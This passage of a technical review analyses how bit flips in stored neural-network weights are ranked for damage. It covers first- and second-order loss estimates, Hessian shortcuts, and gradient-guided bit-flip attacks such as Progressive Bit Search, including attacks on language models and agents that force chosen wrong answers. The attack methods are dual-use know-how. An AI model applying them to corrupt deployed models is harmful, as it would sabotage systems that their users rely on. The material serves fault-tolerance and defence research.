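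*GenBFA* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradients generally become more useful as precision falls, because a flip can then change a weight by less. The paper tested rankings on one layer of an 8-bit language model with eight billion weights. A score that combined the gradient with the size of the weight raised the loss in fewer flips than the gradient alone. If those weights shared a scale and the flips were in the sign bit, every flip changed its weight by the same amount, |δ|, so differences in |δ| cannot explain the improvement. The gradient's ranking would then have been imperfect even in the format that suits it best, as expected if slopes change and units switch on or off as the weight changes.

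## What second-order estimates repair

The second-order estimate adds the curvature at the weight's present value to the first-order estimate:

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½Hδ²

H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight. If H stayed constant from w to w + δ, the slope would change from g to g + Hδ, with an average of g + ½Hδ. Multiplying that average by δ gives the formula. The estimate therefore treats the loss as a parabola instead of a straight line.

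The formula has a long history in pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its least important weights to zero. Galil and colleagues base their account of sign flips on the same quadratic model as two early pruning methods, Optimal Brain Damage (1989) and Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992). Pruning a weight moves it by δ = −w, and flipping its sign moves it by δ = −2w, so the two estimates are:

- Pruning: −g·w + ½Hw²
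- Sign flip: −2g·w + 2Hw²

Compared with pruning a weight, flipping its sign doubles the first-order term and quadruples the curvature term. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, g is zero and the estimate for a sign flip is 2w²H. This is four times the pruning estimate, so both estimates rank the weights in the same order.

Away from a minimum, weights can rank differently for pruning than for sign flips. Suppose one weight has a first-order pruning term of −0.30 and a curvature term of 0.35, and another has terms of 0.20 and 0.05. Pruning the first should raise the loss by 0.05, and pruning the second by 0.25. A sign flip doubles the first-order term and quadruples the curvature term, so the estimates become 0.80 and 0.60, and the first weight ranks higher.

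Galil and colleagues also use 2w²H to justify ranking weights by size alone. If H is about the same for all the weights in a layer, the largest weights have the largest estimates. They also show that, within the quadratic model, if the curvature is at least μ in every direction, flipping the signs of a set of weights raises the loss by at least 2μ times the sum of the squares of those weights. This bound is informative only if μ is positive. If even one ReLU is off for all the data, the loss is flat in the direction of its weights, so μ cannot be above zero.

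### Moderate changes

For the logistic unit in the previous section, the curvature with respect to a weight is the squared input times p(1 − p), which is 0.745 for the weight of 0.1 and 0.083 for the weight of 2.

| Rise in loss after a sign flip | Weight 0.1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.055 | 0.364 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.070 | 1.027 |
| Actual | 0.072 | 1.772 |

For the smaller weight, adding the curvature term reduces the error from 24 per cent to about 4 per cent. For the larger one, it recovers a little under half of what the first-order estimate missed. The rest is missed because the curvature changes along the way. It starts at 0.083, peaks at 0.25 where z passes zero, and ends at 0.131. Its average, weighted by the distance still to go, is 0.176, and using that value in the formula gives the actual rise.

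The simpler expression 2w²H gives only 0.663 for the weight of 2. It omits the gradient term, which adds 0.364 because the unit is not at a minimum.

The expression also depends on the number format. For the sign bit of an INT8 weight, the size of δ does not depend on w, so the curvature term is not 2w²H. When the logistic unit stores its weights as 8-bit integers with a scale of 2/127, 2w²H is about fifty times as large for the larger weight as for the smaller one, but flipping the smaller weight's sign bit does nearly eight times as much damage. With the correct δ of −2.016, the second-order estimates are 2.09 for the smaller weight and 0.36 for the larger, against actual rises of 3.69 and 0.47. These estimates rank the two weights correctly, and both are closer to the actual rises than the first-order estimates are.

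### Very large changes

Flipping the top exponent bit of the weight of 0.1 in FP16 changes it to about 6,552. The curvature term is then ½ × 0.745 × 6,552², so the second-order estimate is a rise in loss of about 16 million. The loss actually falls by 0.096. The first-order estimate was also far too large, but it had the right sign.

With the second training example included, the actual average loss rises by about 3,274, and the second-order estimate is a rise of about 8.2 million. The estimate now has the right sign, but largely by luck, because about 97 per cent of the average curvature comes from the first example, on which the flip lowers the loss.

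The second-order estimate grows with the square of δ, while the logistic loss grows at most in proportion to δ. As the weight of 2 is lowered, the estimate is too low until the weight has moved by about 19, and too high after that. It remains closer to the truth than the first-order estimate up to a move of about 41. A sign flip moves this weight by only 4, but flips of the top exponent bit in floating point usually move it far more than 41.

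In general, if the curvature changes at a rate of at most K, the error of the second-order estimate is at most K|δ|³/6. This bound is tighter than the first-order bound, Mδ²/2, only if |δ| is below 3M/K, which is about 7.8 for the weight of 2. Including curvature can therefore improve a ranking of sign flips but worsen a ranking of exponent flips.

Curvature makes no difference for a ReLU that is off for every example, where H is zero along with g.

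### Shortcuts for the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with n weights has n² entries. For 8 billion weights that is 6.4×10^19 numbers, far too many to store. The diagonal approximation keeps only the n entries that give each weight's own curvature and treats the others as zero.

For a single flip, the diagonal approximation gives the same estimate as the full Hessian, because only one weight moves and every other entry is multiplied by zero. When two or more weights change, the full formula has an extra term for each pair, such as H₁₂δ₁δ₂, which the diagonal approximation omits. In the logistic unit, flipping the signs of both weights raises the loss by 2.3, while the rises from flipping each one separately add up to only 1.84. The diagonal estimate is 1.10, and adding the missing term brings it to 1.30.

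Pairs of flips can also cancel. Galil and colleagues describe an image classifier in which two sign flips gave a relative accuracy drop of 0.81. A third flip in the same convolution kernel, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image, reduced the drop to 0.47, while a third flip in a different kernel instead raised it to 0.94. A diagonal estimate at a minimum with positive curvatures can only grow with each extra flip, so it cannot predict that a third flip would reduce the drop.

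A second shortcut replaces H by g², which takes almost no extra computation once the gradient is known. In the logistic unit, the justification is that g² would equal H on average if the right answers occurred as often as the unit's own probabilities imply. The squared gradient is x²(1 − p)² if the right answer is "yes" and x²p² if it is "no", and weighting these by p and 1 − p gives x²p(1 − p), which is H.

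Real labels do not follow the model's probabilities exactly. For the weight of 2, g² is 0.0083 and H is 0.083, so the substitute is a tenth of the true value. In general, the ratio of g² to H is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so the substitute is too small when the unit is confidently right and too large when it is confidently wrong. It also cannot be negative, so it misses any downward curvature in the loss.

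The order of squaring and averaging matters too. If the gradients of different examples cancel, the square of their average is zero. Squaring each gradient before averaging prevents this cancellation, so the result still reflects every example's dependence on the weight.

### A score that combines size and derivatives

Galil and colleagues use both shortcuts in 1P-DNL, a one-pass version of their magnitude ranking. It computes a gradient from one random input, such as noise or random words, and scores each weight by

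S = |w| + |g·w + ½Hw²|, with H replaced by g²

The method then flips the signs of the highest-scoring weights. The paper presents the second part as the kind of estimate used in Optimal Brain Damage, but it differs from an estimate of sign-flip damage in several ways.

The formula changes the weight by |w|, the same amount as pruning, whereas a sign flip changes it by 2|w|. With the plus sign as printed, the expression strictly describes δ = +w, which doubles the weight. For a sign flip, δ = −2w, so the terms would be −2g·w and 2Hw².

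Replacing H by g² also means the score contains no separate information about curvature. With u = g·w, the second part of the score is |u + ½u²|, which depends only on u. When u is small, this is close to |u| and the sign-flip formula would give about 2|u|, so the discrepancy in δ hardly affects the ranking. For larger values, it can reverse the ranking. The printed expression gives 1.5 at u = 1 and 0.5 at u = −1, while the sign-flip formula, with the same g² for H, gives 0 and 4.

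Finally, g here is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, not of the loss, because the random input has no right answer. Training does not drive this gradient to zero, so the argument for 2w²H at a minimum does not apply. Squaring g gives a standard approximation to the curvature of half the squared sum, not of the sum itself. The score also adds a weight to a change in output, so multiplying all the outputs by ten would change the relative size of the two terms.

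The score may still be useful in practice. Galil and colleagues compared it with magnitude ranking on three language models that write out their reasoning, using 50 mathematics questions. Before any flips, the models answered between 78 and 94 per cent of the questions correctly. The table gives the number of sign flips and the resulting relative drop in accuracy, first with flips allowed in every layer and then only in the early layers.

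| Model and layers | Weight size alone | Size and derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all layers | 14 flips: 1.00 | 4 flips: 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, early layers | 30 flips: 0.02 | 28 flips: 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all layers | 7 flips: 1.00 | Below 0.90 up to 100 flips |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, early layers | 2 flips: 1.00 | 4 flips: 1.00 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, all layers | 87 flips: 0.93 | Below 0.90 up to 100 flips |
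| Nemotron Nano 8B, early layers | 32 flips: 1.00 | 17 flips: 1.00 |

Derivatives made the ranking much better on Qwen3-4B and much worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the method could use all layers. On Nemotron Nano, the result depended on which layers it could use. One answer out of 50 changes accuracy by two percentage points, so test noise can't account for differences this large.

The design of Qwen3-30B-A3B may explain part of the problem. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. If the random input does not reach an expert, that expert's gradient is zero, and the second part of the score adds nothing for its weights. But Nemotron Nano showed the same reversal, and nothing in its name or description suggests that it is a mixture-of-experts model, so this is at best a partial explanation.

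Galil and colleagues tested how much the random input matters by repeating the calculation with ten inputs on each of five image classifiers. The standard deviation of the relative accuracy drop was only 0.02, so the choice of input made little difference there. However, image classifiers do not route their inputs through experts.

They also compared several one-pass scores from the pruning literature on 48 image classifiers, using the average relative accuracy drop over the first ten flips. The scores included |w|, |g·w|, the Optimal Brain Damage score ½Hw², and GraSP, which multiplies each weight by its entry in the product of the Hessian and the gradient. None of these was best on every classifier. Some classifiers withstood flips chosen by magnitude but not those chosen by the second-order scores, and others did the opposite. The combined score was the most reliable overall. Since these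 mixed results motivated the combination, its success on the same 48 classifiers is weaker evidence than a test on new ones would be.

### Ranking bits in small quantized networks

A cleaner test of curvature compares the ranking it gives with the measured effect of every possible flip. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, ran this test on networks small enough to fit entirely on one chip. It soon becomes impractical as networks grow. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) estimates that testing every bit of a ResNet-18 that classifies small images would take 503 days.

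Three of the networks compress sensor readings for a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation is about a thousand times as strong as in space. Physicists there expect roughly one bit flip per chip every 15 seconds. The weights use a fixed-point format with 5 to 8 bits, which works like INT8 with a power-of-two scale. The fourth network classifies small images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset.

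For the detector networks, Weng and colleagues flipped each bit in turn, ran 20,000 inputs, and measured how far the reconstructed readings were from the originals. They called a bit sensitive if flipping it raised the average error at all. For the image classifier, they used the 8,313 test images it normally gets right and called a bit sensitive if flipping it caused even one mistake.

| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits |
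|---|---|---|
| Small detector network | 10,240 | 100% |
| Medium detector network | 12,720 | 63.5% |
| Large detector network | 61,344 | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 459,520 | 82.72% |

The large detector network has about 4,000 sensitive bits, fewer than half as many as the small one, and is the most accurate of the three. In *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications*, Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2024) point out that a chip designer therefore has to choose between a small network that needs protection everywhere and a large one that needs it in few places. Size may not be the only cause, because the three networks also differ in structure and in bits per weight. The CIFAR-10 classifier shows that larger networks don't always have fewer sensitive bits, although its criterion of a single mistake is very strict.

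#### How the Hessian score works

Weng and colleagues never build the full Hessian. They find its top few eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the slope changes fastest when all the weights move together. The eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature in that direction. The method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, and each multiplication needs memory proportional only to the number of weights. With θ for the list of all the weights and v for an eigenvector, the list of scores is

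Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·θ)vᵢ

If the sum included every eigenvector, it would equal the Hessian times θ. A weight's score would then measure how fast its gradient changes when all the weights grow in proportion. The second-order estimate for a flip is related but different, because it needs only the flipped weight's own curvature and δ.

With one training example, the logistic unit's Hessian has a single direction of non-zero curvature, and each weight's score is p(1 − p)·z times its input. The score is 0.57 for the weight of 0.1 and 0.19 for the weight of 2, a 3 to 1 ratio that depends only on the inputs. This ranks the two weights correctly for an INT8 sign bit but wrongly for a floating-point sign bit. Fixed-point weights behave like INT8 weights, so the score suits the networks on which Weng and colleagues used it.

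To rank bits instead of weights, they put the top bit of every weight first, in order of score, then all the second bits, and so on. Their gradient ranking works the same way, with g in place of the Hessian score.

#### How well it ranks

Weng and colleagues compared each ranking with the measured damage by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the top bits alone, the correlations were:

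| Network | Storage order | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector network | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Medium detector network | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Large detector network | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The Hessian ranking was best in all four networks, but its lead over the gradient ranking was only 0.03 to 0.09. For the medium network, the paper reports 0.508 in its text but 0.75 in its chart, so that lead is uncertain. Across all bit positions together, the two rankings were almost tied, at 0.61 and 0.60 in the medium network and 0.50 each in the small one. Ranking higher bits before lower ones, without using derivatives, reached 0.57 in the medium network and 0.46 in the small one.

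The storage-order column is a useful control because it takes the weights in the order the software lists them, layer by layer, and uses no information about the loss. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, storage order did almost as well as the Hessian for the top bit and better for the lowest bit (0.80 against 0.62). A weight's position in the network can evidently predict damage about as well as its curvature.

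Even with a correlation of 0.75, some damaging bits rank far down the list. In the medium network, finding all of the most damaging one per cent would require flipping about 18 per cent of all the bits in Hessian order. The Hessian ranking is also not better on every measure, because the gradient ranking was generally better at finding complete sets of the worst bits in this network.

Some of the error comes from ranking all the top bits above all the second bits. Moving one bit lower in a fixed-point weight halves |δ|, which halves the first-order term and quarters the curvature term. At a minimum of the loss, the second bit of one weight should therefore outrank the top bit of another if the first weight's curvature is more than four times the other's. Weng and colleagues found second and third bits that caused more error than some top bits, and they suggest mixing bit positions as an improvement.

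Even within a single weight, flipping a higher bit does not always do more damage. *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exceptions to later operations such as ReLUs, which can hide a large change. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 0.5. A sign-bit flip that lowers the input by 2 reduces the output to 0, while a flip of the next bit that raises the input by 1 increases the output to 1.5. The smaller perturbation changes the output twice as much. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) reports that the rule that higher bits do more damage fails for a large fraction of the pairs that *PrioriFI* compared.

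*PrioriFI* therefore starts with the Hessian ranking and revises it as actual flips are tested. In three networks, testing bits in the fixed Hessian order found half of the sensitive bits 22.7, 4.2 and 7.0 times as fast as testing them in random order. Revising the order raised the first two figures to 37.5 and 6.0 but lowered the third to 6.7.

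## Why searches guided by gradients still find damaging bits

Since 2019, researchers have used gradients to find small sets of bit flips that ruin a network's accuracy. If gradients misjudge large weight changes, this success needs an explanation. The best-known method is Progressive Bit Search, which Rakin, He and Fan introduced in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) and which *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) still includes as a baseline. It works on networks with integer weights, in rounds:

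1. Run a small sample of inputs through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every stored bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value.
3. Flip that bit in a copy of the network, measure the loss on the sample, and restore the bit.
4. Compare the measured losses of all the layers and make the most damaging flip permanent.
5. Recompute the gradients on the altered network and repeat, until accuracy falls to the level of guessing or the rounds run out.

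The gradient for a bit treats the bit as a number that could move smoothly from 0 to 1. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* writes an integer weight as a sum of its bits, each multiplied by a constant. The first-order estimate of the change in loss from a full flip is therefore g·δ, and the search ranks bits by |g·δ| in step 2. It also checks the sign, and flips a bit only if the estimate is a rise in loss. The search assumes that the loss changes linearly only when it draws up the shortlist, and it makes the choice in step 4 using measured losses.

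*Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes a further step, which is to repeat the search with combinations of two or more bits if no single flip in a round raises the loss.

### The original result and its control

Rakin and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with 8-bit weights, using 256 images from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 fell from 69.8 per cent accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the level of random guessing, after 13 flips among its 93 million bits. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 flips each, and AlexNet needed 17. These counts are medians of five trials. Flipping 100 random bits lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

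However, the search used gradients to pick candidate flips and then measured each one to keep the most damaging, while the random flips went through neither step. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers, so the search measured fewer than 300 flips in 13 rounds and kept 13. A control that isolates the gradient's contribution would draw one random bit from each layer, measure each flip, keep the most damaging one and repeat.

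Such a control would probably do much worse than the gradient. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, found that a single random flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99 per cent of the time. They used the same gradient ranking with a longer shortlist, taking several top bits from each layer and testing every one. Because memory faults can't reach every bit, they then chose the most damaging bit on the list that their hardware could flip. This reduced 12 image and speech classifiers to about the level of guessing or below, with between 2 and 24 flips. ResNet-18 took 24 and ResNet-50 took 23, about twice as many as in the unrestricted search, as one would expect if the search often had to skip its best candidate.

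### Finding one damaging bit and ordering all of them

A search can correct a poor ranking by measuring the damage from each shortlisted flip. In the logistic unit, ranking by |g| put the weight of 0.1 first, although flipping the sign of the weight of 2 did far more damage. A search that shortlists both weights and measures both flips will still choose the weight of 2, so the poor ranking only adds one test.

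A search can therefore succeed with a shortlist of mostly harmless bits. Suppose one bit in a hundred is damaging and the bits on the shortlist are drawn independently. A random shortlist of 20 bits then has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one damaging bit. If using the gradient raises the proportion of damaging bits to one in ten, the chance rises to 88 per cent. This fits the moderate correlations that Weng and colleagues found between gradient rankings and measured damage. Such a ranking puts many bits in the wrong order but is still a good filter.

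The large number of damaging bits also helps these searches. Yao and colleagues found several separate sets of flips for a single VGG-16 image classifier, including sets of 13, 18 and 20 bits that each cut its accuracy from 93 per cent to about 11. They then ran the search ten times on this classifier, each time excluding all the bits already found. The bits found in later searches did nearly as much damage as those found in the first, which suggests that the first search had not used up the most harmful bits and left only much weaker ones.

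An attacker needs to find only one of these sets. A successful search gives little information about the bits it didn't choose, so it is less useful to a defender, who needs to know about all the sets.

### Why integer weights suit the method

INT8 storage limits the size of δ, which removes one of the main sources of error in the gradient estimate. Damaging flips also tend to hit the same bit position. *DeepNcode* (2024) tallied the flips in about 7,500 simulated attacks that used three published search methods on 4-bit and 8-bit networks. Between 71 and 80 per cent of the flips hit the top bit, depending on the number of bits per weight. *SilentStriker* (2025), which searches 8-bit language models, flips only the top bit because that changes the weight most. When only the top bit is flipped, the gradient alone determines the ranking of candidates within a layer that has one scale.

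Bounded changes also make it worthwhile to recompute the gradients after each flip. But in floating-point networks, Levy and colleagues found zero gradients after their first flips, so a second round would have had no way to rank the bits.

Rakin and colleagues excluded floating-point networks for a different reason. In their test, flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight was enough to break ResNet-18, so a search seemed unnecessary. Levy and colleagues got a different result with VGG, a larger image classifier, which they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. One random flip of a top exponent bit had no effect on average, and 15 gave a relative accuracy drop of 0.13, with a wide spread between trials. A single flip chosen with the help of gradients gave a drop of 0.82. So gradients can help in floating point too, at least when every candidate is a top exponent bit and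 the search combines the gradient with the size of the weight.

### Damaging bits outside the shortlist

A search never measures the bits that its ranking leaves out. If a weight has a small gradient but flipping one of its bits would be disastrous, the search doesn't report it, and the results look the same as if the weight were safe.

In an FP32 language model with 1.8 billion weights, Guo and colleagues' method found 71 bits that each did critical damage alone, while their adaptation of the 2019 search found none. When they limited the adapted search to flips that kept weights within their usual range, it broke the model but needed 13 flips. A better adaptation might have found some of the 71 bits. Their method also uses gradients, multiplied by the size of the change, so the comparison is evidence only against the way the adapted search uses them.

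*TFL* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model with 8 billion weights. The attack was meant to make the model give a chosen wrong answer with little effect on its other answers. In one setting, a search that selected bits by gradient alone used all its allowed flips without producing that answer, while a search with a different score succeeded. In a related test on BF16 weights, the gradient search still did worse when restricted to flips within the normal range of weights, so very large values of δ can't be the whole explanation.

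*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* first tests flips in weights with large gradients, and tests weights with small gradients only if none of those flips helps the attack. This can recover some of the damaging bits that a search of only large-gradient weights would miss. But if a flip in the first group helps even slightly, the search leaves the second group untested, even if it contains a much better flip.

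### How much the results vary

If the search reliably found the worst bits, the number of flips it needed should depend mainly on the network. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) trained five copies of each of two 8-bit image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The copies differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The researchers ran the search five times on each copy, using a different sample of 256 images each time. The table gives the lowest and highest average flip counts among the five copies.

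| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips, and most of the variation, come as accuracy falls from 25 to 11 per cent, when the network is already useless. The numbers of flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, the usual measure in this field, are therefore the least stable figures in the table.

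The number of flips a search needs depends on the sample of images as well as the training run. For one copy of VGG-11, the five searches had a standard deviation of 52 flips. Rakin and colleagues needed between 8 and 31 flips in five trials on one ResNet-32. Yao and colleagues found one reason for the sample's influence. The flips usually push nearly all inputs into a single class, and the images used to compute the gradients largely determine which class. When the sample came from just one class, 18 flips sent 99.6 per cent of all test images to that class. A bit's place in the ranking thus depends partly on the images, whereas a vulnerability index should describe the bit's effect on the network's normal operation.

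Some of the variation comes from δ. Hector and colleagues examined a published VGG-11 that collapsed after only 10 flips. They found that nearly all its weights were close to zero, but each layer had one with a magnitude of about 3. The largest weight sets the scale for the layer, so flipping the sign bit of any other weight changes that weight by about 3. These few outlying weights made the network fragile, so its flip count is weak evidence about VGG-11 in general.

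Hector and colleagues also found a case where the search missed a better option. They put a convolutional layer in front of a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The standard search made almost all its flips in the last layer, where the gradients were largest. When they allowed it to flip bits only in the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20 per cent. The standard search could have made those same flips, but choosing bits round by round never led it to them. Restricting the search to the first layer doesn't always help, though. On the perceptron without the convolutional layer, the restricted search needed about 40 more flips than the standard one to bring accuracy down to 50 per cent.

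The gradients in the combined network also changed during the search. After ten flips in the last layer, the gradients in the first layer had grown considerably, although no bit there had changed. Backpropagation computes gradients from the output towards the input, multiplying by the weights of later layers. A flip in a late layer can therefore change how the search ranks the bits in all the layers before it.

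### Gradient-filtered and direct search side by side

Raghapur and Stamp applied a version of Progressive Bit Search to four kinds of model that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless, all with parameters stored as 8-bit integers. For the two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), they selected the weights with the largest gradients and measured the accuracy after each flip in the selection. For the hidden Markov models and support vector machines (which classify by drawing a boundary between two groups of training examples), they used no gradients and measured the effects of candidate flips directly.

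Five bit flips chosen by direct search cut the simplest support vector machine's accuracy from 98.7 to 57.4 per cent. Harmless apps make up 57.4 per cent of the data, so the damaged model was probably classifying nearly every app as harmless. The hidden Markov model's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 79.4 per cent after five flips and to about 57 per cent after 24. The accuracy of both neural networks declined gradually. Raghapur and Stamp conclude that the traditional models depend on a few critical parameters, while importance in neural networks is spread over many.

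The comparison can't establish this because the type of search changed along with the type of model. A gradual decline could mean that a network has no critical weights, or that the gradient filter left them out. The perceptron results suggest a problem with the search. When Raghapur and Stamp confined the search to the output layer, accuracy fell nearly to chance within 13 flips. The search over all layers could have made the same 13 flips, but it reduced accuracy slowly. Either the filter excluded some of those bits, or early choices elsewhere in the network led the search away from them.

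But the type of search probably doesn't explain everything. A more complex support vector machine, whose boundary depends on many training examples, kept nearly all its accuracy through many rounds of direct search. Some models do seem to spread importance widely, and a direct search of the perceptron would show whether it does too. Testing each flip once is feasible, because the perceptron's weight matrices hold about 36,000 weights, or 290,000 bits.

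The original Progressive Bit Search, by Rakin and colleagues, measures the loss after each shortlisted flip. Without that step, the method would depend entirely on the gradient estimate. Raghapur and Stamp also write, incorrectly, that it scores bits analytically without testing them.

### When flips cancel

Even a perfect ranking of single flips would not give the best set of flips, because flips interact. A convolution kernel offers a case simple enough to calculate. It multiplies each number x in a small patch of the image by a weight w and adds up the products to get an output y. Flipping the sign of weight i turns wᵢxᵢ into −wᵢxᵢ, which changes the output by −2wᵢxᵢ. If a second weight, j, also changes sign, the total change is

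Δy = −2(wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ)

Galil and colleagues use this formula to explain why a second flip in a kernel can undo part of the first. The formula is exact because the output is linear in the weights. The two changes cancel completely if wᵢxᵢ = −wⱼxⱼ. They cancel partly if the two products have opposite signs and the second is less than twice the size of the first.

Kernels that detect edges are prone to this. They compare one side of a patch with the other, so they have positive weights on one side and negative on the other. Suppose the weights are 2 and −2. On an evenly lit patch, where both inputs are 1, flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output by −4, but flipping both signs leaves it unchanged. If the second input is 0 instead, the second flip has no effect, so flipping both changes the output by −4. If the second input is −1, each flip changes the output by −4, for a total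 of −8.

To see which case dominates, Galil and colleagues average the squared change over many patches:

E[(Δy)²] = 4(wᵢ²Σᵢᵢ + wⱼ²Σⱼⱼ + 2wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ)

Here Σᵢᵢ and Σⱼⱼ are the variances of the two inputs, and Σᵢⱼ is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The formula assumes that the inputs average zero. Suppose the inputs are neighbouring points in a photograph, which usually have similar brightness, and that their variances are 1 and their covariance is 0.9. If the weights are 2 and −2, flipping one sign gives an average squared change of 16, but flipping both gives only 3.2. If the second weight were +2, flipping both would give 60.8. For two weights of equal size and opposite sign, the second flip reduces the average squared change whenever the correlation between their inputs is above one half.

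A list of separate scores can't represent this, because the last term depends on both flips together. Galil and colleagues address the problem in convolutional networks by allowing only one flip per kernel. This helps because another flip in the same kernel can reduce the damage, as the third flip did in the classifier described earlier. In another of their tests, with flips only in the first layer of a ShuffleNetV2 classifier, the relative accuracy drop was 0.595 after one flip, 0.537 after two and 0.824 after three.

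Interactions between flips also affect searches that measure every step. Yao and colleagues found that adding flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage. In one trial on a 4-bit ResNet-56, Rakin and colleagues counted 23 flips but only 21 changed bits at the end, so the search must have flipped one bit and later flipped it back. By that round, restoring the bit did more damage than any other candidate on the shortlist.

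When a search tests flips separately and never remeasures between them, adding more flips can reduce the measured accuracy drop. In the small digit classifier of Levy and colleagues, described earlier, the relative accuracy drop peaked at 0.97 with 35 flips, then fell to 0.93 with 70 and 0.89 with 140. Levy and colleagues attribute the decline to flips with conflicting effects, but part of it may come from the accuracy measure. With 35 flips, the network was less accurate than random guessing. With 140, it may have given every image the same answer, which would raise its accuracy to about one in ten. Under either explanation, exact tests of single flips did not predict the effect of the whole set.

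Recomputing the gradients more often helps considerably. In a separate experiment, Levy and colleagues made 70 flips in each network, keeping the weights within their original range, and varied how many flips they made before recomputing the gradients. The table gives the relative accuracy drop.

| Rounds and flips per round | Small network | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 70 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 2 rounds of 35 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
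| 5 rounds of 14 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10 rounds of 7 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 14 rounds of 5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The drop on VGG rose from 0.08 to 0.84 with the same number of flips and the same scoring formula. The bottom two rows differ by less than the spread between trials, so going beyond ten rounds brings no clear gain.

Recomputing accounts for the flips already made, but the search still takes the best step in each round, so it can miss two bits that do harm only when flipped together. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to look for such combinations. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of bits, measures the effect of each whole set on a language model, and repeatedly mixes and alters the best ones. However, all the sets come from a pool of bits first selected by gradient, so the algorithm cannot find a combination if one of its bits has too small a gradient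 to enter the pool.

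## Indexes that multiply the gradient by the size of the change

The smallest fix to a gradient ranking is to score each flip by |g·δ| instead of |g|. One forward and one backward pass give g for every weight, and the number format determines δ for every bit, so each score needs only one more multiplication. *ObfusBFA*, which ranks weights by |g| alone, could switch to |g·δ| without running the network again.

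For a sign or exponent flip in floating point, the change δ is a fixed multiple of the weight w. A sign flip gives δ = −2w, and an exponent flip that multiplies the weight by 16 gives δ = 15w. If every candidate undergoes the same flip, the multiple is the same for all of them, so the simpler score |g·w| ranks them in the same order as |g·δ|.

In INT8, δ does not depend on w, so |g·w| is the wrong score. In the INT8 version of the logistic unit, |g·w| is about seven times as high for the weight of 2 as for the weight of 0.1, but flipping the sign bit of the weight of 0.1 does more damage.

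The score |g·w| comes from pruning. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) defines a parameter's importance as the square of the change in loss from removing it. Removing a weight means δ = −w, so the first-order estimate of importance is (g·w)², which ranks parameters in the same order as |g·w|. Both scores discard the sign of the change, so a parameter whose removal would lower the loss can rank as high as one whose removal would raise it.

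On large image classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93 per cent between their estimates and measured importance. They removed whole filters, each made of many weights, so their result does not test the estimates for single weights. Clearing a high exponent bit is the bit flip most like pruning, because it sends the weight almost to zero. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* found that flips from 1 to 0 made little difference to accuracy, so the pruning evidence is strongest for a kind of flip that has little effect.

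### Treating the top exponent bit as continuous

Levy and colleagues arrive at |g·w| by a different route. In FP32 the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent field. If b is that bit and w₀ is the weight's value when b is 0, then

w(b) = w₀ × 2^(128b)

A real bit is either 0 or 1, but the formula also gives a value for every number in between, so it has a slope:

dw/db = ln(2) × 2^7 × w ≈ 89w

Multiplying by g gives the slope of the loss with respect to the bit, about 89·g·w. The factor of 89 is the same for every weight, so the search only has to find the largest |g·w|.

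The slope greatly underestimates how far the weight moves. For a weight of 0.5, it gives 44, but the flip moves the weight by 1.7×10^38, which is about 4×10^36 times as far. The gap is this large because the weight grows exponentially as b goes from 0 to 1. However, the factor is the same for every weight whose top exponent bit goes from 0 to 1, so the scores rank these weights exactly as |g·δ| would.

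The cancellation fails if the list mixes bit positions or directions. The table compares the slope with the actual change for each exponent bit, in multiples of the weight.

| Exponent bit | Slope | Real change, 0 to 1 | Real change, 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 255 | 0.996 |
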